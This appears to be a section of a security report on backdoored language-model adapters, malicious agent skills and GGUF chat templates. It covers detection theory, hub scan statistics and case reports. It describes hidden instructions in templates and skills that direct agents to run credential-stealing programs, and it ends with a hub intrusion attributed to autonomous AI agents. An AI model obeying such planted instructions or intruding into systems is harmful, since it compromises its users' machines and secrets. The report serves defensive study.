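In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors directly in the transformer, the design behind current language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, nobody can efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor, even with access to the weights, but the backdoor is not fully undetectable. Testing the model's behaviour on many possible triggers would fail, but inspecting its weights might still reveal something odd.

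Eggen and colleagues tested a related backdoor in two modern image classifiers. None of five existing defences could neutralise it without making the model unusable. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the backdoor is undetectable, assuming the buyer has no clean model for comparison. They also criticise Choudhary and colleagues' proof about pre-trained image classifiers because it compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original instead of the original.

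No one has proved that a backdoor can be undetectable to someone with full access to the weights of a language model in the form people publish them. There is no such proof for a low-rank adapter on a public base model either. An adapter probably gives an attacker less room to hide a backdoor, since the buyer can subtract the base model's weights, but the buyer still has no clean version of the adapter for comparison.

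### Backdoors made by poisoning

Most research on backdoors in language models uses poisoned training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that cryptography cannot protect a trigger rule that enters a model only through the labels of its training examples.

Let V(x) be 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on m examples labelled according to V. If the backdoor works, the model can tell triggers from other inputs, so it has learned V from m examples. A defender with m labelled examples of the same kind can repeat the training and learn V equally well. If V is too complex for any efficient method to learn, the attacker's training fails too.

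Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The defender's model classified each input as a trigger or not. The table shows average accuracy on new inputs, where 50 percent is no better than guessing.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy (%) | Defender's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position in a list of numbers | 90 | 89 |
| A secret key that combines all 16 positions | about 50 | about 50 |
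| Sentence structure | 86 | 84 |
| Writing style | 79 | 80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90 | 88 |

With the secret key, the attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

A buyer who has just downloaded an adapter lacks labelled examples because they have no triggers to learn from. Kaneko acknowledges that obtaining these examples is the remaining barrier, and tested an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. When a backdoor required one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight phrases, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and for ten phrases, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact output the attacker wanted, which a real buyer would not know.

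The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training. Hubs accept files regardless of how they were made, so an attacker can use either method. But the result applies to simple poisoning such as Lelle's.

### Checking each input

A defender could also check each input as it arrives instead of judging the model itself. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a clean function f, then receives a random trigger and must produce an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a small share ε of inputs. The defender sees either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it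 would win too easily.

One defence against backdoors trains several new models, each on a separate sample of the suspect model's outputs for random inputs. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 outputs has at most a 20 percent chance of containing an altered one. To check a given input, the defender compares the new models' outputs with the suspect model's and rejects the input if most of them differ.

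With unlimited computing power, this works reliably when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which functions of the given type can produce every possible pattern of answers. An efficient version exists for every type of function that can be learned efficiently. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no efficient defence works for general circuits, the networks of logical operations that can represent any computer program. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so the positive result is little help with an arbitrary language model.

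Defence can nevertheless be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches an answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, and the defender only has to check whether an input led to unusually many of them. Christiano and colleagues proved that this check works when all inputs are equally likely. Nobody has found an equally simple check for language models.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

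*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove a backdoor's effect without first detecting it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Because an attacker may have chosen the input, the methods don't rely on the model's answer to it, and instead work out the correct answer from its answers to other inputs.

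Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 2 mg per kilogram. A backdoored model gives the right dose for almost every animal but recommends 8,740 mg for a cow of 437 kg. The clinic asks the model about two random weights instead, such as 310 kg and 520 kg, and gets 620 mg and 1,040 mg. The straight line through these points gives the correct dose of 874 mg at 437 kg. The clinic repeats this with other random weights and takes the median, so a few bad answers don't affect the final dose.

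Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a more general version of this works under certain conditions. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the buyer can test. The true answers must be close to a linear function of the inputs, and the inputs must be spread evenly over a known range. The attacker may control the model completely but not the true answers. Other versions cover polynomials and some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

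The accuracy requirement is strict. To guarantee an answer within δ of a clean reference model's answer when there are n input measurements, the basic method needs a suspect model that is accurate to within

δ / (20n)

on most inputs. If the dose depended on 20 measurements and the clinic could tolerate an error of 10 mg, the model would have to be accurate to within 10/400 = 0.025 mg.

No such method can work for all data. If the true answers have no structure, the answer to one input can't be inferred from the answers to others, and cleaning the model takes about as much data as training a new one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether broader kinds of real data have suitable structure. It is hard to see what structure in a chatbot's answers would correspond to the straight line. LoRA-Patch also works without detection, but it has no such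 guarantee.

A simpler method, proposed in the 2022 paper, runs the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. This protects against alterations smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can make larger alterations, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

### What this means for someone downloading a module

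Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor. When the buyer has the weights, their proofs cover only two simple networks, so the conclusion goes further than what they proved. But the proofs are a good reason not to believe a hub that promises to certify any model as free of backdoors by inspecting its weights. A clean result means only that the inspection found no sign of the attacks it was designed to detect.

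Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion by a statistical argument in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They prove that no detector can work against all attackers without assumptions about the attacker, unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They also stress that detection can work in specific situations, which fits the mixed results of the adapter detectors.

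These theorems are not evidence that real attackers use cryptographic backdoors, or that current detectors miss cruder ones. An attacker whose victims never inspect the weights has no reason to build a cryptographic backdoor. Detectors are still worth running because they can make simpler attacks harder.

A customer can also ask the trainer to prove that the training followed an agreed procedure, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss methods for doing this. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, for example by having the customer supply them, and producing it would take considerably more computation than the training itself. The two sides would also have to agree on a procedure in advance, which may be hard for the rural clinic because it wants the veterinarian's adapter for the very reason that it doesn't know how to train one.

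## Scans of public hubs: how common malicious modules are

Companies and researchers have scanned public hubs to find out how often attackers upload malicious modules. Their totals for Hugging Face range from 5 malicious models to 51,700 unsafe or suspicious ones, mostly because the scans counted different things.

### Models on Hugging Face

Protect AI, which sells security software, has scanned models for Hugging Face since October 2024. Its *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and recorded 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. The affected models equal about 3.7 percent of the repositories and average almost seven issues each.

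Protect AI treats any file that can run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", so the figure of 51,700 is not a count of attacks. It may include, for example, a harmless model that a student saved with custom code. The rule makes sense as a warning to someone about to open a file, since attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless code, but the figure is nearly useless as a measure of how many people are attacking the hub. The Next Web (2026) nevertheless used it to argue that the problem of malicious models had "scaled".

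In an earlier count, Protect AI found that 3,354 of more than 400,000 models, or about 0.8 percent, could run code. Hugging Face's scans had not marked 1,347 of those 3,354 as unsafe. The share has since more than quadrupled, but Protect AI also extended its scanner to more file formats and kinds of threat, so the rise may be weak evidence of any change in the hub itself.

JFrog, a competitor that also scans Hugging Face, advertises that its method eliminates 96 percent of the false positives produced by the platform's existing scanners. This figure doesn't show how many of the scanners' alerts were false, and JFrog has an interest in making other scanners look noisy.

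Researchers have also looked for attackers by comparing the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded. They found 1,574 possible look-alikes and considered 10.4 percent of these (about 164) suspicious or harmful. They also found 625 look-alike datasets, and 42 percent of those they sampled showed signs of deliberate impersonation. A similar name is weak evidence of bad intent, because people routinely include the base model's name in the name of their own version. But comparing names can reveal impostors that file scanners would miss because their files contain no malware.

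The most recent scan also has the lowest total. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on the security site Malspark, reports a 26 November 2026 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two actors, with 2,428 downloads in total. The title probably overstates the number of victims, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and some people who downloaded a model presumably never ran it.

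All five models were in GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own computer. The malicious code was in the chat template, a small program inside the file that turns each conversation into the text the model reads. It added instructions that users could not see. Two of the files also contained Windows malware, and their uploader activated the templates only in a later update. A user could remove the hidden instructions and the malware without changing the model's weights.

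Five in 3.27 million is one in 655,000, but that isn't the overall rate of malicious models. The total includes repositories without GGUF files, which could not have contained what Düzgün found. The count of five also leaves out any malicious models that Hugging Face or the uploaders had already deleted.

In May, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described a malicious adapter that would also have fallen outside this count. Its weight files used the unsafe pickle format, and opening them ran commands, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but people could still download it when Ali reported it.

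Even two searches for malicious chat templates produced different counts. *Canary*, an undated audit of 185,000 GGUF models, lists 24 malicious templates and no false positives. That is almost five times the total Düzgün found in a smaller collection. *Canary*'s definition of malicious includes templates that suppress content or react to what the user typed, which need not involve malware. The two audits may also have taken place months apart.

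Some studies examine only part of a hub. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) covers the 4,023 most downloaded of 555,755 repositories and gives a 2 percent margin of error. That margin would be correct for a random sample, but the most downloaded models probably come from better-known publishers and get more scrutiny, so they don't represent the rest well.

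### Agent skills

Malicious agent skills have been far more common, at least on one hub. ClawHub is the public hub for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that can read files, run commands and send messages for its user. According to Snyk (2026), a security company, publishing a skill there in early February 2026 took one text file and a week-old GitHub account. New skills had risen from under 50 a day in mid-January to over 500 a day.

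Koi, another security company, examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 11.9 percent. A single campaign accounted for 335 of them. Excluding that campaign, 6 of the remaining 2,522 skills were malicious, or 0.24 percent. The 11.9 percent figure therefore mostly reflects how many near-copies one group had uploaded. By 16 February, the hub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

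Snyk scanned 3,984 skills at about the same time, nearly all from ClawHub, and confirmed 76 as malicious (1.9 percent). Its scanner had flagged 534 for at least one critical issue and 1,467 for an issue of any kind. Snyk called the 1,467 "malicious payloads" in its headline and reported prompt injection in 36 percent of skills, but the table below the headline gives a figure of 2.6 percent for prompt injection on ClawHub. The 36 percent is the share of skills with any issue, which includes skills that read web pages or have access to a trading account.

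Snyk's later, more careful write-up, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues), keeps the 76 confirmed cases but does not call the 1,467 malicious. It puts the share of ClawHub skills with exposed passwords or keys at 0.7 percent, compared with 10.9 percent in the original post.

Koi probably found more malicious skills than Snyk because its findings were quicker to confirm. Both companies checked by hand, but Koi's findings included 335 nearly identical skills. Snyk counted only skills its staff had reviewed, and *Technical Report* (2026), its account of the scan, says they did not have time to review everything the scanner flagged, so its count of 76 is a minimum.

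Two academic scans found lower rates than Koi. *ClawdPwned* identifies 49 of 2,556 ClawHub skills as likely malicious, and *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirms 157 among 98,380 skills. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reported that the antivirus company ESET looked at 900,000 skills. During the first half of 2026, the number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to over 25,000.

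| Scan | Skills examined | Malicious | Share (%) | What counted as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first report | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9 | Each finding checked by a researcher |
| Koi, 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | under 8 | The same campaign and others |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9 | Flagged skills confirmed by hand, review incomplete |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9 | "Likely malicious" |
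| ESET, in Palmer | 900,000 | over 3,000 | 0.3 | Blocked as malicious |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16 | Confirmed malicious |

The highest estimate is older and second-hand. According to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Bitdefender found that about 17 percent of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious.

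The larger collections have lower rates, as one would expect if a few attackers flooded one small hub with malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) supports this explanation, since 81 percent of the 703 malicious skills it collected from real hubs came from two accounts. A prevalence figure for skills can therefore go out of date within days if a hub removes accounts like these.

The share of malicious skills also differs from a user's risk of installing one. Snyk's scan found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, another hub. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against relying on popularity, because people can inflate download counts and some malicious skills had many downloads before they were removed.

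VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 skills submitted to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files. This sample can't be used to estimate how common malicious skills are on any hub, because people are more likely to submit a skill they already distrust, while an automated system might submit everything it finds. The service checks skills more thoroughly than an ordinary virus scanner does. In its AI-based check, which VirusTotal (2026) introduced in February, a language model reads the instructions together with any scripts and summarises what the skill would do.

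Most of these organisations sell protection against the threat they are measuring. Snyk's post recommends Snyk's own tools, and Koi's ends with an invitation to prospective customers. Such companies also have the staff and data to scan whole hubs, which few others have done. Their commercial interest seems to affect headlines and loosely defined categories more than hand-checked counts. Snyk's confirmed rate of 1.9 percent matches that of *ClawdPwned*, though the two studies used different definitions.

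### False alarms when malicious modules are rare

Suppose a hub has 226,310 repositories with GGUF files and five of them are malicious. A detector finds all five but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The number of false alarms is

0.01 × 226,305 ≈ 2,263

so only 5 of 2,268 alarms, or 0.2 percent, are real. If checking an alarm takes half an hour, one reviewer needs about 28 working weeks to find the five. To bring the false alarms down to five as well, the detector could flag only one harmless repository in 45,000. Merely demonstrating such a low rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 136,000 harmless files in a row without an alarm.

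More generally, if a share π of modules is malicious, and a scanner flags a share t of the malicious modules and f of the harmless ones, then

share of alarms that are real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

*AgentTrap* (2026) measured the detection and false alarm rates of several skill scanners, using 91 malicious and 50 harmless skills. The scanner that caught the most, which uses a language model as a judge, flagged 50 of the malicious skills (55 percent) and 4 of the harmless ones (8 percent). On ClawHub, where Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, this scanner would raise about 187 correct alarms and 201 false ones, so almost half of its alarms would be correct. In the collection of 98,380 skills with 157 malicious ones, it would raise about 86 correct alarms and 7,860 false ones, so only about 1 percent would be correct. The false alarm rate is imprecise because it is based on only 50 harmless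 skills, but even if it were half or double the measured rate, alarms would be correct far more often on ClawHub than in the larger collection.

*SkillsMetric* (2026) describes an automatic scan of 138,133 skills that flagged 2,414 (1.75 percent). The researchers read the skills with the highest scores and found that most were legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners and programs for testing a company's defences, which need many of the same commands as an attack. Because the scan read only each skill's main instruction file and skipped its scripts, the researchers call 1.75 percent a lower bound on risky content. That is fair, but it is not a lower bound on malicious skills, because the flagged skills include legitimate tools.

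Adding more scanners can make the problem worse. In *Context Matters* (2026), five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills, and at least one of the five flagged 19.29 percent. Suppose that each scanner wrongly flagged 4 percent of harmless skills, independently of the others. Then the share of harmless skills with at least one flag would be

1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18.5 percent

A hub with no malicious skills could therefore produce nearly the same result. The calculation is only a rough guide because real scanners make some of the same mistakes, but the researchers also suspect that many of the flagged skills are harmless. Their own classifier, built on GPT-5.3, labelled 38.8 percent of skills malicious.

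An operator could instead require several scanners to agree before flagging a skill, which reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Choosing how many must agree is hard without knowing which scanner is correct. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) pairs the hub's own verdicts with the results of three scanners to measure how often they disagree. A disagreement shows that at least one verdict is wrong, but not which one. *After the Party* (2026) points out that the closest earlier study of these scanners used an automatic label as its reference and left human judgement for later.

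### What scanners miss

Snyk reported that its critical-level detectors caught 90 to 100 percent of confirmed malicious skills. Its scanner had already flagged those skills, so the figure doesn't measure how many malicious skills it missed. *MalSkillBench* independently tested Snyk's scanner on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The scanner caught 28.7 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 82 harmless ones. Most of the malicious skills were artificial, which may make the test harder than real life.

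VirusTotal's detection rate in the same test depended heavily on where the skills came from. It caught 87.9 percent of the 703 malicious skills from real hubs but only 21.6 percent of the whole set, which works out at about 7 percent of the rest. It raised only four false alarms. In *AgentTrap*, where the researchers uploaded each skill as a package, it flagged none of the 91 malicious skills. VirusTotal is evidently good at recognising malware from known campaigns and much weaker against unfamiliar attacks. The skills from real hubs were also ones that somebody had already found, so even 87.9 percent probably overstates the share of real malicious skills it catches.

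A scan also checks a skill only as it was on the day of the scan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9 percent of ClawHub skills fetch instructions or code from an outside address while running. The owner of that address can change what the skill does without touching the files that the scanner checked. Pinning the skill doesn't prevent this, because its own files and their hashes stay the same.

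The Hugging Face scans described here look for code, known malware, suspicious templates or misleading names, not for behaviour trained into a model's weights. Protect AI also searches some formats for architectural backdoors, which are part of a model's structure, but adapters like the ones Dong and colleagues built do not contain these. The scans also do not check whether the documents in a retrieval corpus are true.

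### Poisoned weights in the wild

The confirmed malicious modules in these scans did harm through code, chat templates or written instructions. None was confirmed to have harmed real users through behaviour deliberately trained into its weights. Dong and colleagues likewise found no trojaned adapter on the public reporting platform they searched. People probably don't notice most such modules, so the absence of confirmed cases isn't reassuring.

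Suppose n poisoned modules are in use, and each has a probability q that someone notices the problem, establishes that it was deliberate and publishes the finding. If the discoveries are independent, the chance of no public case at all is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that a given poisoned module is reported, were 50 percent, five poisoned modules would all go unreported only 3 percent of the time, so an absence of reports would be strong evidence against there being that many. With q at 1 percent, even fifty poisoned modules would all go unreported 61 percent of the time. Nobody knows the true value of q, but there are good reasons to think it is low. Malware leaves files and network connections that an investigator can trace, whereas an adapter that recommends one manufacturer's drug leaves only a recommendation, which a vet may well consider reasonable. Even a user who noticed the pattern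 would struggle to prove intent.

Testing a random sample of adapters for harmful behaviour would give better evidence. If a perfectly reliable test found nothing in N adapters, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, with 95 percent confidence. For a sample of 3,000, that limit is 0.1 percent, or 36 poisoned adapters among the 36,000 that Liu and colleagues' search returned. If the test caught only half of all backdoors, the limit would double to 72 adapters. No available test is reliable when the trigger is unknown, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

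There is still some reason to expect poisoned weights to be rare for now, because thieves have easier methods. In *MalSkillBench*, 86.3 percent of the malicious skills from real hubs used the same simple trick, a request to install a fake prerequisite. Someone who wants passwords has little reason to train a backdoor while this trick works. The argument is much weaker for an attacker, such as the drug manufacturer, who wants to influence a model's answers, because stealing passwords would not achieve that.

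## Case reports of hijacked names and silent updates

A case report follows one attack from start to finish, unlike a scan, which counts suspicious modules across a hub. If a criminal carried out the attack, the report shows that criminals use that route, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar attacks went unnoticed. Impostor modules are also much easier to notice than poisoned weights, so they are probably overrepresented among the known cases.

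Security companies also stage their own attacks, using a harmless program in place of malware. These tests show that an attack method works, but not that anyone else has used it. As with the scans, the details that outsiders can check deserve more weight than the companies' own figures.

Downloads are not people here either. A clinic whose server fetches the dose adapter afresh every night adds 30 downloads a month by itself.

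### Names whose owners have left

A request for a model on Hugging Face contains two names, the author's and the model's. If an author deletes their account, anyone can register the author's name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42 showed what an attacker could do with such a name when other people's software still requests it.

If the veterinarian closes the account, the clinic's next request for the dose adapter fails, and someone there has to find out why. If a stranger then registers the veterinarian's old name and uploads a different adapter under the same title, requests work again. The clinic may well assume the hub had a temporary fault.

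Now suppose that a software company bought the adapter first. The veterinarian transfers the repository to the company's account, and the hub redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the clinic doesn't have to change anything. But if the veterinarian then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's files take precedence over the redirect. The clinic receives a different adapter, with no interruption to warn it.

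Saraf and Balassiano looked for such names in Vertex AI, a service that runs models for customers on Google's computers. Customers can pick a Hugging Face model from a catalogue, where a green check mark means Google has verified that the model can run on Vertex AI. Several models still had the mark although their authors' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of these account names, uploaded their own model under the original model's name and had Vertex AI run it. The model connected back to them and gave them access to the isolated environment where it ran.

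The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent, where a real attacker would have gained initial access to the customer's systems. Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that requested models under names anyone could register. Some of these projects were well known, and some still worked normally because of redirects, so their users had no reason to suspect a problem.

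Since Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned its catalogue daily for models whose authors have disappeared, and it blocks customers from deploying them. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no comparable change at either company and wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* also mentions a fix only at Google. Google's scan does not protect someone who downloads the same model directly from Hugging Face.

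Pinning would have stopped this attack, because a request for the original commit would have failed instead of delivering the stranger's files. Customers of a cloud catalogue don't write the request, though, so the cloud company would have to pin the commit. A failed request would also leave the clinic without its adapter, so Saraf and Balassiano advise organisations to keep their own checked copy of any model they depend on.

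This was a demonstration, and the researchers report no victims. They removed the harmful part of each model afterwards.

### A false OpenAI release

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation among the most popular models on Hugging Face. Its uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation, but had added instructions to run a program that came with the download. On Windows, this program fetched malware that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

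HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the imitation reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", and the likes support this, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names following one of two automatic patterns. The download count is therefore close to useless as an estimate of victims, but it helps explain how the attack worked on people, since a model at the top of the list looks as if many others have already tried it.

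Hugging Face removed the imitation after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer then found six more models, all uploaded under a different account on 24 April, that contained a nearly identical program and took commands from the same address. The attacker had therefore probably been active on the hub for almost two weeks before the report.

The attacker used a look-alike of OpenAI's name rather than taking over its account. This is easier than hijacking a real name, and it evidently worked. Pinning a version would not have helped, because the harmful program was already there for the first user to download. Pinning also would not have kept the program's behavior constant. The program fetched its commands from an outside address each time it ran, so the attacker could change them without touching any file on the hub. Users would have been safer reaching the model through a link on OpenAI's own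 site.

### Models that became harmful days after upload

Two of the five malicious models that Düzgün's scan found in November 2026 were examples of a silent update. The uploader advertised all five as "uncensored" versions of well-known models, meaning that someone had removed the original maker's restrictions. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that such versions often don't come from the original maker, so users have to trust whoever altered the model. People who want an adapter for an obscure fictional character have to place similar trust in whoever made it.

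The uploader opened the account shortly before the attack and published the two models on 22 and 24 November, with harmless chat templates. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the uploader also created 12 empty repositories under the same account on 22 November and named them after models that people expected other companies to release. Presumably the uploader meant to fill them once users began searching for those names.

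On 26 November the uploader replaced both templates. From then on, the models prompted users to run a command that started a Windows program, which had been in the files since the first upload. Düzgün happened to scan the hub the same day and published the results the next day. Faisal (2026) reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 28 November. The harmful templates were therefore online for only about two days, partly by luck. A check of the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with these two models, and according to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs raised no alert about the files even after the change.

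By 27 November the two models had 1,488 and 458 downloads, about 80 percent of the total for all five. These counts combine downloads from before and after the change. They also do not show how many computers the attacker infected, because opening the file did no harm and users had to run the command themselves. Faisal reports that the total for all five had risen to 2,807 by 28 November, though some of the last downloads may have come from researchers examining the files.

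Pinning would have helped some of these users. A person who downloaded a model on 25 November and pinned that version would not have received the new template. The Windows program would still have been on their disk, but without the command that started it. Someone who first downloaded it on 27 November would have pinned the harmful version. Many people who run models at home download a file once and keep it, which protects them from later changes as a pin does. The delayed change was probably more useful for getting past early inspections than for reaching people who already had the file.

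A hash was more useful after the attack than before it. KIberblick found that Ollama, another site for downloading models, still offered a copy of one of the other three models on 29 November, with 173 downloads. The copy had a different name, but its hash matched that of the malicious file in Düzgün's report, so KIberblick could identify it without downloading it. Hugging Face can remove a model from its own hub, but not from other sites or users' computers.

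Researchers already knew that chat templates could be misused in this way. Düzgün credits the company Pillar Security with demonstrating hidden instructions in templates in July 2025, 16 months before these attacks. Fogel and colleagues later tested the method in a laboratory on 18 models and four of the programs that run them. Switching to safetensors, a safe weight format, does not prevent this attack, because models in that format come with the same kind of template in a separate file.

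### Cloned skills that turned malicious

The clearest case of a silent update involves copies of agent skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The copies appeared on Vercel's hub, skills.sh. The original skills were harmless, and the copies were too at first. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the attack from public records. Zenity Labs belongs to a company that sells security for AI agents, but it gives dates for each step that others can check.

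| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker registers a web address and a GitHub organisation with names similar to Paperclip's, and copies the whole project |
| 5 July | skills.sh first shows installs of the copied skills, including one with 2,264; the skills are still identical to the originals |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code to the copied project but leaves the skills alone |
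| 11 July | The attacker adds harmful installation instructions to the skills, which are on the hub's trending list the same day |
| 1 August | Zenity Labs notices the skills |
| 2 August | Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, remove the skills and the copied project |

The instructions told agents to download and run a program that searched more than 100 places on the computer for passwords and access keys. Users had trusted a familiar name, a high install count and a spot on the trending list. The skills had started building this reputation while they were harmless and kept it after the change.

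Zenity Labs found the skills three weeks after they became harmful, while looking for examples for a conference talk. Vercel and Microsoft then acted within 12 hours. Detection was much faster on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, where people found one of the same attacker's two packages in under two hours and the other within an hour.

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole group of skills, but Zenity Labs warns that this is not a count of separate users. In its figures for 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs and six skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. People probably installed the six together, so the hub counted each person about six times. The counts for individual skills later reached nearly 300,000, which is a more reasonable upper estimate of the group's users. Even that includes repeat and automated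 installs, and an install does not mean that the agent followed the harmful instructions.

Pinning would have protected only the early users. Someone who installed a skill between 5 and 10 July and pinned that version would have kept the harmless text. But suppose that the leading skill gained 7,800 installs on each of the six days after 5 July, starting from 2,264. That makes

2,264 + 6 × 7,800 = 49,064

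installs before the change, or about a sixth of the nearly 300,000 it may have reached in the end. The other five sixths came later, and those users would have pinned the harmful version. This is only a rough estimate, since the daily number is known for one day, but the conclusion would hold even if the early numbers were twice as high.

Pinning also wouldn't have revealed that the skills were copies. A user who compared the account name with the one on Paperclip's own site would have avoided both versions.

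Removing the skills from the hub did not delete them from computers that already had them. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that users have to delete them by hand. It also reports that Zenity found hundreds of empty names that someone had apparently reserved for future attacks, much like the empty repositories in the November case.

### A skill whose linked page changed

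A skill can also become harmful while every file in its folder stays the same. The security company AIR staged such an attack and described it on 22 June 2026. AIR wrote a skill for designing a web page with Stitch, a Google tool. Its instructions were for the agent to install Stitch by following the documentation at a web address that AIR controlled. At first, the address led to Google's genuine documentation.

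To find users, AIR then submitted the skill to a GitHub collection that had about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and the skill now appeared to share the collection's popularity. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers, who were unlikely to read a skill's instructions closely. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the page at the address with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

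AIR says that it reached about 26,000 agents in this way, some of them on company accounts. The Hacker News (2026) says that nobody has confirmed either claim. The number may be accurate, but it's the weakest part of the evidence, because only AIR has seen the messages that the script sent back. AIR was also preparing to launch its own skill marketplace, which its account of the experiment promotes.

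The rest is easier to check. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) retraced the experiment through the records on GitHub, including the submission, the maintainers' review and the skill itself, which was still public on 23 September. Hoppe found no malicious line in the skill. Most of the instructions are what an honest author would write for a new tool that changes often, and only the documentation address is wrong. To notice this, a reviewer would have had to know that Google publishes the Stitch documentation somewhere else.

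All the skill scanners that AIR tried marked the skill as safe, because they examine the files in the skill's folder and those files contained no attack. AIR is not the only group to have shown this weakness. The Hacker News notes that Trail of Bits had got malicious skills past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier. Criminals had also been hosting the harmful part of a skill outside its folder for months.

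Pinning does not prevent this attack on this or any other skill that fetches its instructions from an outside address. An operator could save a copy of the linked page and pin it with the skill, but the copy would go out of date, and instructions for a new tool especially need updating. The alternative is to limit the damage by requiring approval before agents install software or send data, which is inconvenient for a marketer who installed the skill to avoid technical questions.

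### An intrusion at the hub itself

In all these cases an attacker offered users a particular module. Someone who controlled a hub's servers could in principle alter any module on it, including those from trustworthy authors. In July 2026 an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's internal systems, but no one has found that the intruder reached the public modules.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that began with a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's automatic dataset processing to run code on one of the company's computers. The intruder then collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. A hub that opens strangers' files to display or convert them takes the same risk as a user who opens them, but has far more at stake.

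The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face detected it with a monitoring system that uses language models to sort through alerts. On 16 July the company announced that the intruder was a group of autonomous AI agents, but it did not yet know which models they ran on.

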